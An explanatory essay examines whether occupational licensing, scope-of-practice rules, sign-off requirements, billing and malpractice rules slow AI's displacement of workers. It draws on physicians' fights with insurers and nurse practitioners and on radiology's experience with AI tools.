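# Occupational licensing and scope-of-practice rules as brakes on AI's effect on jobs

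## What licensing laws reserve for humans, and why they might slow AI

An occupational licence is a government permission without which it is illegal to do a defined kind of work for other people. In the United States, doctors, lawyers, pharmacists, electricians, barbers and commercial truck drivers need one. States issue most of these licences. AI systems can now do part of the work that licensing laws reserve for people, such as diagnosing an illness, choosing a drug or advising on a contract. Some economists, investors and writers on AI expect the laws to slow the replacement of human workers however good the systems become. People who expect this tend not to distinguish between the human's legal role in the work, the number of people employed to do it, and their pay, though a law can protect one of these without protecting the others.

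Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, distinguish licensing from two milder kinds of state regulation. Under state certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who meet the standard may use the job title. Registration requires practitioners to notify the state but sets no standard of skill. Only licensing bars people without the credential from doing the work. In the health professions, a licence also comes with a scope of practice, which sets out what its holder may do and under whose supervision. Doing reserved work without the licence is called unauthorized practice. A sign-off rule, by contrast, requires a licensed human to approve a result before it takes legal effect, even if a machine produced it.

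A state board usually runs each licence. It sets the entry requirements, disciplines licence holders and acts against people who do reserved work without a licence. On many boards, working members of the profession hold most of the seats. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board when it ordered non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court ruled against that board in 2015, holding that a board controlled by active practitioners is not automatically immune from antitrust law. Boards like it would be among the first to decide whether an AI product does work reserved for licence holders.

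### How licensing grew, and who asked for it

In 1950 about one American worker in twenty worked in a licensed occupation. Carollo and colleagues, who coded state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, put the share at 23 percent by 2020. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner 2026) puts it at roughly 25 percent by the early 2000s. In surveys, about a fifth of workers say they hold a licence, which is twice the share in unions. Hartley and Kleiner also compared 44 countries and found that the typical one licenses about a quarter of its workforce, with Denmark at 14 percent and India at 42.5 percent.

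New licensing laws account for about two thirds of the growth in American coverage. Carollo and colleagues estimate that if states had passed none after 1950, coverage would have reached only 12 percent, through employment shifting towards occupations that already needed a licence. Licensing is concentrated in health care and social services, which employ just over a tenth of American workers but around a third of licensed ones, while manufacturing has almost no licences. Software developers, graphic designers and secretaries, whose work language models can affect quite directly, don't need a licence.

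Protecting the public, the official reason for licensing, partly explains which occupations states license. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on how serious a mistake would be, how complex the tasks are and how closely workers deal with the public. Occupations with high scores were licensed in more states, and earlier. Competition also mattered. To isolate its effect, the researchers predicted how many European immigrants would enter each trade in each place in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They based the predictions on where earlier arrivals had settled and what work people from each country did, so that local demand for labour would not drive the result. Trades with a larger predicted inflow were more likely to end up regulated. Political organisation had a separate effect. In nine large occupations, including medicine, law and nursing, the chance that a state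 regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association.

If competition from immigrants led incumbents to seek regulation, competition from software might do the same. This is an inference, and the comparison is imperfect. The number of new licensing laws passed peaked in the early 1970s and has since fallen sharply, and the professions most often discussed in connection with AI have had licences and associations for generations. These professions are more likely to push for a wider definition of the work reserved for licence holders, or for a new rule requiring human involvement, than for a new licence. The rules that professions win tend to last. States permanently repealed less than 5 percent of the policies in the database, in some cases after the trade had nearly disappeared (horseshoers, watchmakers), and more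 than half of the certification and registration rules later became licensing requirements.

### From a reserved act to slower substitution

The argument that licensing slows AI's effect on jobs is about substitution, meaning AI doing work that somebody would otherwise have paid a person to do. On this argument, a statute reserves an act for licence holders, and only a human can meet the conditions for a licence, which typically include training and an examination. A company whose software performs the act for customers is therefore practising without a licence, however good the software is, unless the law changes or a licence holder agrees to take responsibility for the result.

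Licences are only one of the ways in which law requires a person. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, sorts the requirements by what they fix:

- Who may act. This is the occupational licence, and for Rinehart the strongest exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify on its own.
- Whether humans must be present. American freight trains need a crew of two, where European countries have gone down to one.
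- Who decides. Software may sum up all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- Who controls the machine. An airliner needs a pilot and a copilot even when automated systems do most of the flying.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers must supervise their trading algorithms.

Legislatures are still reserving tasks for humans. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurers' decisions on coverage or reimbursement.

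These requirements reserve very different amounts of labour for humans. A crew rule sets the number of workers on each train, so employment rises and falls with the number of trains. A rule that a person must make a decision doesn't set how long they spend on it, which may be an hour or ten seconds. A rule that a person must take responsibility may require only one executive's signature at a large company. The number of jobs the law protects therefore depends on which kind of requirement applies, which people making the general argument usually overlook.

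### The argument in debates over AI's pace

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the most sweeping version of the claim in March 2023, when he wrote that AI cannot raise overall unemployment because it is "already illegal across most of the economy" (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen*, in *Fortune*). He argued that technology makes lightly regulated goods such as televisions and software cheaper every year, while health care, education and housing get more expensive, so the regulated sectors take up a growing share of spending and leave technology less of the economy to disrupt. He later tied the point to licensing in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, where he named doctor licensing and teacher unions as forces that could in effect outlaw AI in medicine and schools. He regards this as a danger. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen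 and Girishankar, 2026), he still attributes many of the biggest barriers to institutions rather than the technology.

Andreessen's claim that AI is illegal in "most of the economy" overstates the reach of licensing by a factor of at least two. He included housing, schools and government, where other rules and interests block AI. "Illegal" is also the wrong word for much licensed work, since a doctor or lawyer who uses AI and takes responsibility for the result is generally within the law.

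Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread more slowly and give law a smaller role in slowing it. Their essay on AI as a "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. They looked at some 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to make consequential decisions about individuals, and found that most still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a main reason. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. In their account, regulation often enforces a limit that would exist anyway because errors are dangerous. A 2026 essay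 by the pair for the same institute again lists regulation as one limit on the speed of diffusion, alongside the need to build products and change how organisations work.

On Andreessen's view, AI would spread quickly if a state repealed its licensing rules, whereas on Narayanan and Kapoor's, hospitals would still spend years testing it, reorganising and working out who is responsible for mistakes. The sepsis tool is an old system and a poor guide to the mistakes a 2026 model makes, though it may be a fair guide to how long a hospital takes to trust one. Narayanan has also explained the growing number of radiologists without mentioning law. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, he suggested that a job may be more than the list of its tasks.

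In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben_West (2025) uses the legal barriers to argue the opposite of Andreessen. He was responding to a *New York Times* article that treated the survival of radiologists as strong evidence against predictions of mass job loss. He replied that patients may not legally use AI in place of a radiologist, that providers may not bill for an AI radiologist, and that malpractice insurance does not cover one. He sampled ten AI radiology products with a chatbot's help, then checked each by hand. Patients could not legally use any of them, and only one had a billing code, which paid only when the product was combined with human labour. He concluded that people have fairly secure jobs if their customers may not hire anyone else, but that most people do not work under such rules and so should take little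 reassurance from radiology.

Ten products is a small sample, and a commenter raised a more serious objection, that hospitals, not patients, would decide whether to replace people with AI, and that the law may bar unsupervised AI because it does not yet work well enough. If so, part of the legal barrier reflects the limits of current products and should ease as they improve. Ben_West replied that such rules are only loosely tied to safety, and gave the example of eyeglasses, which Americans cannot buy without an examination by a licensed human.

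Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, try to put numbers on the brake. They break 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and have four language models score each activity *d* for technical feasibility, *T*, from 0 to 3, and for the consequences of failure, *R*, from 1 to 5. A rule *f* turns the two scores into an automation index. At *R* = 5 (injury or death) the index is zero however capable the AI. At *R* = 4 (severe litigation risk) it cannot exceed 0.3. It reaches 1 only when the technology is mature and the risk slight. A task then takes the value of its least automatable activity, and an occupation the average of its tasks weighted by their importance, *w*:

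$$OAI = \sum_{t} w_t \, \min_{d \in t} f(T_d, R_d)$$

Each task takes the score of its lowest-scoring activity, so a task with four activities at 1 and one at 0 scores 0, even though the average is 0.8. On this measure, 4.4 percent of occupations are highly exposed and 51.4 percent score low.

The ranking of occupations is more trustworthy than the percentages. Gao and Huang chose the caps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as rules of thumb, so their finding that risk limits automation largely follows from their own assumptions. When they loosened or tightened the caps, the percentages changed but the ranking hardly did. The index also does not measure licensing, since dishwashers, whom no licensing board protects, score zero alongside floor sanders and oral surgeons. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat regulatory exposure more simply, as one of the costs a firm weighs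 when it compares a person with a machine. That probably describes most sign-off rules better, because they make substitution more expensive without forbidding it.

The most direct case against regulation as a lasting brake comes from an older paper, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which asked whether AI could push world economic growth above 30 percent a year and considered regulation as one objection. They grant that laws against unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals would create an artificial bottleneck, but judge it "unlikely" that regulation would block such growth rather than just delay it. They argue that the gains would be so large that governments would have strong reasons to allow the technology and firms strong reasons to get round the rules, while the cost of building it keeps falling. As a precedent, they cite England, which banned the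 emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep its new industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s smugglers often got both out anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans as futile.

Export bans are a weak precedent for licensing because they are harder to enforce. A ban has to stop goods and people at a border, whereas regulators can easily monitor a hospital that bills insurers and answers to a state board, and incumbents will help them. Many licensing laws have lasted a century, but none has yet held back anything as valuable as AI.

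A formula in the same review gives a rough estimate of how much licensing could limit growth. Suppose AI does most tasks in almost unlimited quantity and people keep a fraction *f* of them. If tasks depend on one another to a moderate degree, and all the workers and other resources freed elsewhere move into the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/*f*². With *f* at a tenth, this gives the hundredfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate. If licensing reserved a fifth of all tasks, to take an illustrative figure, the gain would still be 25-fold. But the formula assumes that displaced workers can move into the reserved tasks, and licences keep people out. If nobody can move, the factor drops to 1/*f*, or five, and a fivefold rise amounts to 30 percent a year only if it happens within about six years. In a model like this, strict licensing could therefore keep growth below 30 percent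 a year, but it would have to exclude machines entirely from the reserved tasks, which sign-off rules do not.

Rinehart does not discuss Erdil and Besiroglu's review, but gives law much more weight than they do, and expects rules on who may hold a licence or certify a decision to determine how deeply AI transforms the economy. The two views differ partly because of time scale. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether rules can hold for several decades, so a fifteen-year delay would hardly matter to them, even though it would cover half of a doctor's career.

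### Where licensing law stops

Licensing laws govern work done for others, so a person needs no licence to ask a chatbot about their rash or to draft their own will with one. Each such use may replace a paid visit to a professional. Individuals in American courts may also file their own motions, although companies generally may not. Rinehart's objection to the idea of a superintelligent lawyer for everyone, that a human lawyer would still have to file the motion, therefore doesn't apply to individuals who represent themselves. It is harder to say whether the firm that supplies the chatbot is itself practising law or medicine.

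Licensed firms also employ many people whose work requires no licence. Clinics have staff who transcribe notes and handle bills, and law offices have paralegals. Architectural and civil drafters score 0.65 on Gao and Huang's index, among the fifteen most exposed occupations. Many of them work for licensed architects and engineers, but an employer's licence doesn't protect a drafter's job from AI.

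Occupational licensing does not cover AI research. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, which implies that they do not need one now. Medical and legal licensing might slow research indirectly by reducing the revenue or data that developers get from those fields, but medical and legal boards have no authority over the development of new models. The argument that licensing slows AI therefore applies much more to how fast people lose work to AI than to how fast AI improves.

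Even when a task is reserved for licence holders, jobs can be lost if the rule only requires a human to sign off. Suppose a task takes a licence holder 10 minutes unaided, and checking and approving a machine's version takes 4. One person can then cover 10/4 = 2.5 times as many cases, so an office that needed 100 licence holders can legally handle the same caseload with 40. All 100 keep their jobs only if the caseload grows to 2.5 times its original size. If the task fills only half of their working day, the office needs 70 for the original caseload.

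The number of jobs a signature requirement preserves depends on how long a careful check takes. AI saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the work, but if the check shrinks from 4 minutes to one, ten people can do the work of 100. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licensing law has no terms for what a credential attests when a model produced the substance of the work. Among other remedies, it suggests making signers strictly liable for the AI output they approve. That would give them a reason to read more slowly, and so would preserve more jobs than a signature requirement alone.

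AI could change what licensed workers earn without changing how many of them have jobs. Hartley and Kleiner find that licensed workers earn roughly 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed ones, and limits on entry are one likely reason. These limits can be tight. In the United States, first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50 percent, according to figures on the blog Conversable Economist. In a profession that short of people, as Ben_West notes of radiologists, AI could reduce the demand for human hours without putting anyone out of work, and wages would fall instead. Wages could also rise if cheaper service brought in so many new cases that there weren't enough licence holders to spend even a few minutes on each.

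## Physicians against insurers and nurse practitioners

American doctors have twice defended their control of medical decisions against a cheaper alternative. Insurers used algorithms to decide which treatments they would pay for, and nurse practitioners gradually won the right to do much of a family doctor's work. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, Dranove and Garthwaite (2024) use the fight with insurers to predict how physicians will respond to AI. The two economists wrote the chapter for a conference in September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and their account of the technology is now more dated than their account of physicians' incentives.

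### Utilization review

In utilization review, a third party checks whether a treatment is necessary, usually as a condition of paying for it. It began in the 1950s, when labour unions and some health plans refused to pay for an operation unless an independent surgeon agreed. In 1972 Congress set up panels of local physicians to write standards of care and review doctors' claims. In principle, the panels could publish advice, which Dranove and Garthwaite call a complement to the physician's judgement. They could also penalise doctors who departed from it, substituting the panel's judgement for the physician's. They did little of either, because they publicised their guidelines badly and had no real power to punish. The bodies that replaced them in 1982 were nearly as ineffective.

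Commercial insurers went much further, usually through outside companies. Interqual, one of the largest, would authorise payment for a hospital stay only if the illness was severe enough on objective clinical measures and the planned care generally required a hospital. A nurse in the doctor's office supplied the data, an Interqual employee (typically another nurse) typed it in, and an algorithm applied the criteria. The doctor might step in only if the case failed the criteria. Licensing law did not prevent this because, formally, the insurer was deciding what to pay for, and the doctor remained free to treat the patient anyway. But few patients could afford a hospital stay themselves.

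In a Commonwealth Fund survey from the late 1990s, 60 percent of physicians reported serious problems with outside reviews and limits on their clinical decisions. They complained that the review algorithms were opaque and left out what they knew about a patient, such as whether she took her pills or had help at home. The reviews also took time, which cut doctors' hourly income. Many states exposed insurers to malpractice claims, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop insurers from overruling physicians, and President Clinton proposed a bill of rights for patients. Researchers could not find consistent savings from the reviews. According to Dranove and Garthwaite, by the early 2000s insurers no longer threatened to withhold payment from doctors who ignored their guidelines, and the reviews had become purely advisory.

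That overstates the retreat, because physicians limited insurers' power but did not end it. Later in the same chapter, Dranove and Garthwaite describe getting approval as a burden doctors still face, and suggest that insurers may want a laborious process because it discourages low-value requests. Rinehart also counts seven recent state laws that require human involvement in insurers' decisions, which would have little purpose if insurers had stopped refusing claims.

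Doctors have been more receptive to guidance they may ignore. In a 2016 Deloitte survey, 61 percent said the benefits of treatment protocols outweighed the drawbacks, although 44 percent said protocols limited their clinical decisions. From this contrast, Dranove and Garthwaite infer that physicians will tolerate AI that complements their work and stubbornly resist AI that replaces it. They suspect physicians would win a direct fight with insurers because patients trust their doctors more. Developers who expect such a fight may never build the products that would start it, in which case nobody would see a product blocked.

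One episode is limited evidence for this, and physicians are in a weaker position now than in the 1990s. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson 2026), a review of the market for doctors' work, reports that 41 percent of physicians practised alone in 1983, compared with 12 percent now, and that health systems employ 55 percent. Many hospitals now keep part of any money they save, so they have their own reasons to press their medical staff to use AI, even if insurers don't overrule doctors. Patients might also change sides. In the 1990s insurers nearly always argued for less care than the doctor wanted, but an AI system that catches illnesses doctors miss would sometimes recommend more.

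### Fees, training places and liability

Dranove and Garthwaite's most interesting mechanism concerns prices. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, sets doctors' fees from a scale that most private insurers also use. The scale gives each of several thousand services a number of relative value units, which reflect the physician time, staff time and overhead that the service takes:

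$$\text{fee} = \text{relative value units} \times \text{dollar multiplier}$$

Private insurers set their own multipliers, but they generally take the relative prices of services from the scale. If AI lets someone with less training perform a service almost as well as a doctor, the doctor's fee for it stays the same unless AI also changes how long the service takes.

Suppose an office visit carries 3 units and the multiplier is $33, so a physician's fee is $99. Medicare pays a nurse practitioner who bills independently 85 percent of the physician's rate, or about $84. Suppose also that the physician's greater skill saves the insurer $20 a visit in missed diagnoses and repeat appointments. The physician is then worth the extra $15. If AI shrinks the skill advantage to $5, the insurer saves $10 by sending the patient to the nurse practitioner. In an ordinary market, the physician would cut the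 fee to $89 and keep the patient. Under the fee scale, the physician's fee stays at $99 and the patient goes to the nurse practitioner.

A clinic has an even stronger incentive to switch. Gottlieb and Nicholson put average pay in 2024 at $129,000 for nurse practitioners and $265,000 for physicians in the lowest-paid primary care specialty. If each sees 4,000 patients a year (an illustrative figure), the clinic pays the nurse practitioner $32 a visit and the physician $66. Many insurers pay the full physician rate when a nurse practitioner works with a physician, so the clinic gains $34 on each visit it moves from a physician to a nurse practitioner. If the insurer pays 85 percent of the physician rate, the clinic still gains $19.

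The supply of physicians adjusts slowly too. Medical graduates need a residency, a hospital training post, before they can get a licence, and committees made up mostly of physicians control how many residents each specialty may train. Forecasts have also shaped the numbers, often badly. In 1981, a federal advisory committee predicted that the country would have 145,000 too many physicians by 2000. Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools, and the number of graduates hardly changed until the mid-2000s. By then, the committee's successor was predicting a shortage of 85,000.

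Dranove and Garthwaite argue that these limits help determine who gains from AI. If AI shifts work to nurse practitioners, many more people can train for that job, and competition among them may keep their pay down. Much of the gain would then go to clinics, patients or the owners of the AI. Physicians would be slow to leave medicine even if their pay fell, because their other career options are far worse.

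Malpractice law can both discourage and encourage physicians' reliance on AI. American courts generally hold the physician responsible for a treatment decision even when an insurer advised on it. A California court ruled in *Wickline v. California* (1986) that a physician who disagrees with an insurer's refusal must appeal it. A doctor who blindly follows an AI system could be liable in much the same way, and might be the only defendant a patient can easily identify when several companies helped build the system. But a doctor who ignores a correct recommendation also risks a lawsuit, so agreeing with the systems becomes safer as they become more accurate. Liability may therefore keep physicians signing off on decisions while reducing the time they spend on each one.

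In *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"*, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024) name four main barriers to AI, one from each main chapter of the conference volume. The four are incentives, management, data and regulation; licensing is not among them. Ariel Stern's chapter on regulation covers the approval of medical devices. She blames uncertainty about the rules and the difficulty of regulating software that changes often. Sahni and co-authors blame management and doubt that the way physicians are paid is the obstacle. Staff at Duke Health who had put more than 15 AI tools into use disagreed, reporting that most uses bring a health system no financial return, especially when insurers pay a fee for each service.

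Sahni and co-authors also estimate that AI could cut American health spending by 5 to 10 percent, or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Part of that saving would come from administration. The people who handle bills and appointments need no licence, so licensing cannot hold back that part, but the 5 to 10 percent range does not show how large it is.

### Nurse practitioners

The University of Colorado started the first nurse practitioner programme in 1965. Today a registered nurse qualifies as one by completing a two-year master's degree or a doctorate, passing a national examination and getting a licence from the state's board of nursing. In states with restrictive scope-of-practice laws, nurse practitioners also need a formal agreement with a physician, who may have to review charts or approve a written list of conditions the nurse may treat. States that grant full practice authority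 do not require this agreement.

Ten states and the District of Columbia had granted nurse practitioners full practice authority before 2006, and 21 more states had done so by 2021, according to *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025). Other counts range from 27 to 34, probably because researchers classify the laws differently, a problem that McMichael and Markowitz (2023) tried to fix in *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws*. Physicians' groups opposed many of these changes, citing patient safety. In 2021, legislators in 22 states introduced 42 bills on nurse practitioners' powers, and six passed. Nineteen states still required a physician's involvement more than half a century after the first nurse practitioner programme opened.

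Gottlieb and Nicholson explain the physicians' losses by the growing power of the buyers of medical care. Before 1980 these buyers were mostly scattered and had little reason to organise against entry barriers. Now the three largest private insurers cover 122 million people, and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, is the second-largest item of state spending. Insurers and state governments gain from cheaper staff and would also gain from cheaper software.

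Employment of "mid-level" practitioners, such as nurse practitioners, physician assistants and nurse anaesthetists, has grown nearly three times as fast as employment of physicians. They have also taken on harder work. In 2005 nurse anaesthetists mostly treated low-severity patients, but by 2021 they no longer did.

Gottlieb and Nicholson estimate how readily nurse practitioners replace physicians by comparing areas with different shares of college graduates, since physicians like to live where graduates do. A change in the graduate share that raises nurse practitioners' relative pay by 1.1 log points lowers their relative numbers by 2.25 log points. The ratio, about 2, is the elasticity of substitution, meaning that when nurse practitioners become 1 percent cheaper relative to physicians, their relative use rises by about 2 percent. The estimate assumes that areas with more graduates differ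 only in the supply of each profession, which is doubtful because graduates may also prefer to see a physician.

### Evidence on safety

Like a sign-off rule for AI, a supervision requirement makes a physician legally answerable for work the physician did not do. In *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*, Markowitz and Smith (2023) studied what happened when states dropped this requirement for nurse practitioners. Using a national register of malpractice payouts from 1998 to 2019, they compared changes in the 20 states that switched to full practice authority during that period with changes in states that kept oversight. Payouts against nurse practitioners fell by an estimated 16 to 22 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Licensing boards did not discipline significantly more nurse practitioners for unsafe care or improper prescribing. As a check,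 Markowitz and Smith ran the same analysis on registered nurses, whom the reforms did not affect, and found no effect.

The study had only about three payouts against nurse practitioners per state per year, so it could easily miss a modest rise in harm. The result for physicians is firmer because it rests on an average of 181 payouts per state per year. Those payouts fell by 21 to 24 percent, probably in large part because physicians were no longer liable for nurse practitioners they had supervised. *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael 2017) had earlier found a fall of up to 31 percent. Physicians' associations fought to keep supervision even though it exposed physicians to lawsuits. They may have believed their own safety argument, but supervision also gave physicians control over competitors and, in many practices,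 a share of those competitors' earnings.

Ahn used a federal household survey covering 2010 to 2019 to study which patients moved to nurse practitioners, comparing 14 states that granted full practice authority in that period with nearby states that did not. Patients with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to nurse practitioners, a rise of 46 percent, while visits by healthier patients hardly changed. If nurse practitioners took only the easy cases, one would expect the increase to be among healthier patients.

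The effects on health are less clear. Among the sicker patients, the chance of a diabetes diagnosis rose by 8.1 percentage points. Self-rated physical health fell by 0.61 points on a 100-point scale among people with two or fewer conditions, too little to matter clinically, and emergency visits rose slightly. Nurse practitioners may have found previously unnoticed illnesses or given somewhat worse care, and Ahn cannot rule out either explanation. They prescribed more often after the reforms but did not clearly follow antibiotic guidelines any better. The survey does not cleanly separate nurse practitioners from other nurses, which makes all these estimates less certain.

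McMichael's later work suggests that the reforms changed legal responsibility more than daily practice. *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (2025) found little evidence that either group began offering specialty services once states relaxed the rules. According to a University of Alabama School of Law summary, he has also found fewer deaths from causes that health care can prevent, especially in rural areas. If practice barely changed, the malpractice results mostly measure the value of supervision rather than whether a nurse practitioner is as good as a physician.

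In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) directly compare nurse practitioners with physicians in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which let nurse practitioners work independently. They used quasi-random variation in whether patients saw a nurse practitioner or a physician. An early version covered 1.1 million cases at 44 sites, with 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians, according to *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*, in Becker's Hospital Review. In a July 2022 draft, Chan and Chen estimated that nurse practitioners lengthened stays by 11 percent and raised costs by 7 percent. In the latest version, they also report a higher rate of preventable hospitalisation within 30 days. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that the cost of this lower productivity outweighed the savings in pay.

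The American Medical Association (AMA), which campaigns against independent practice by nurse practitioners, has promoted the paper heavily, for instance in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. The paper is strong evidence about emergency care, but most of the argument over scope of practice concerns primary care. Chan and Chen also found that productivity varies more within each profession than between them. Many nurse practitioners therefore outperform many physicians, and the licence is a poor guide to which clinician will do better. The study supports the AMA's claim that physicians do better on average much more strongly than it supports requiring a physician to supervise every nurse practitioner.

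### What physicians lost

Physicians lost part of their exclusive legal role, but there is little sign that they lost work. In Ahn's study, the sicker patients who had more visits with nurse practitioners had only 0.02 fewer visits a year with primary care physicians. Stange (2013) found that growth in the supply of nurse practitioners and physician assistants had very little effect on the market for office-based care. The number of physicians per person rose by 0.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2022. Demand grew quickly enough to employ both groups, partly because the population over 64 grew by 140 percent between 1980 and 2025. Gottlieb and Nicholson note that, despite repeated forecasts of a shortage, patients waited an average of about 20 days to see a family physician in 2022, much as they had in 2009.

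Physicians' pay grew unevenly. Many physicians earned four to six times as much as a typical registered nurse in 1980, and eight to ten times as much in 2024. Primary care physicians, who compete most directly with nurse practitioners, did less well. Adjusted for hours and years of training, their career earnings are slightly lower than lawyers', while other physicians' are substantially higher. Gottlieb and Nicholson think that competition from nurse practitioners limits primary care pay, and that specialists may benefit, since a surgeon who hands routine visits to a nurse practitioner has more time for well-paid procedures. This is plausible, but their evidence is national trends, and comparing physicians' incomes before and after each state's reform would be a better test.

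Nurse practitioners are an imperfect guide to AI, partly because they fit into existing institutions. A state could examine them, license them through its existing nursing board, and suspend those who harmed patients. Some bills cite them as a precedent for licensing AI, but a board cannot deter a program by threatening to suspend it, so discipline would have to fall on the company that supplies the program or the clinic that uses it.

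Nurse practitioners also arrived slowly, and they expect a salary. Each one needs a nursing degree and then at least two more years of study, so physicians had decades for rising demand to make up for the competition. A company can run thousands of copies of a program as soon as it has the computers. Gottlieb and Nicholson's elasticity comes from fairly modest differences in pay between places, but if it held for software at a tenth of a nurse practitioner's cost, use relative to physicians would rise a hundredfold (10²), faster than any nursing school could train people.

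## Radiology, prescribing and pharmacy

Radiology has more AI products than any other branch of medicine, so it is the usual test of whether software replaces physicians. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 residency places in diagnostic radiology, 4 percent more than the year before, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article in the magazine Works in Progress. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over that decade, so the real increase was about 9 percent.

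### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models and sorts imaging software into two classes. Assistive tools need only match products already on the market, but a licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the report. Autonomous tools need no physician, but their makers must prove that the software will reject any image it cannot handle. IDx-DR, one of the few to pass, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It can be used only for adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and if glare or poor focus spoils a picture, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Developers who retrain a cleared model need a new clearance, so products on sale lag behind the best systems.

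Malpractice insurers add another barrier. Works in Progress reports that their contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one insurer, Berkley, has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one software fault could injure many patients at once. The company behind IDx-DR works around this barrier by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if they used it according to the label.

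Payment rules can slow the adoption of imaging software, but they can also speed it, even when the software doesn't help. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for a screening mammogram if they used an early form of computer-aided detection, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, the clinics that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

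The only licensing rule among these barriers is state law that treats diagnosing a patient from a scan as the practice of medicine. Device clearance is federal product regulation, billing codes are payers' rules, and malpractice exclusions are terms in private contracts. The FDA and insurers refer to licensing law when they specify a "licensed physician", but their requirements would remain if a state repealed its medical licensing law.

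The tools have also been too narrow to replace radiologists. Most models are designed to detect a single finding in one kind of image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developers did not use. These figures describe the specialised models of the past decade. More general systems could remove this limit well before the legal limits change.

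Demand for scans may matter most for radiologists' jobs. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. Nobody lost a job, results came back in half the time, and doctors ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

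In a 2012 study at three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work and nothing else, each radiologist could handle roughly 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as many cases, so demand would have to rise about 56 percent to keep them all employed. A reader of the article objected that the 36 percent is misleadingly low, because the researchers counted meals, teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never perform. If radiologists spent 60 percent of the day reading scans, demand would have to grow to 2.5 times its current level.

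The demand and legal explanations work together, though the first is often offered as an alternative to the second. Digital imaging created jobs because a person still had to read every extra scan. If hospitals could let software read the extra scans alone, demand could double without creating any work for radiologists. The rules on who must read a scan therefore determine how many jobs growth in imaging creates.

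### What the radiologist adds

The best recent evidence on radiologists working with AI comes from one hospital system that introduced an FDA-approved tool for spotting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists as sites adopted the tool at different times. Radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the AI's positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. They rejected 30 percent of the positives at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Patient mortality did not change.

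The number of scans rose by 16 percent, while the number each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the system needed about 58 percent as many radiologists for this work (1.16/2). They do not show that anyone lost a job. Diagnostic speed stayed the same, so the hospitals may have given these scans to fewer people and moved the others to different work. Still, the result shows how a hospital could have a person sign every scan while using far fewer people to do it.

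It is less clear whether the radiologist's signature improves the diagnosis. Some radiologists in the study rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so the check a patient got depended heavily on who was on duty. When radiologists diagnosed a clot after the AI had reported none, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54 percent of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologists may have been wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot in that time.

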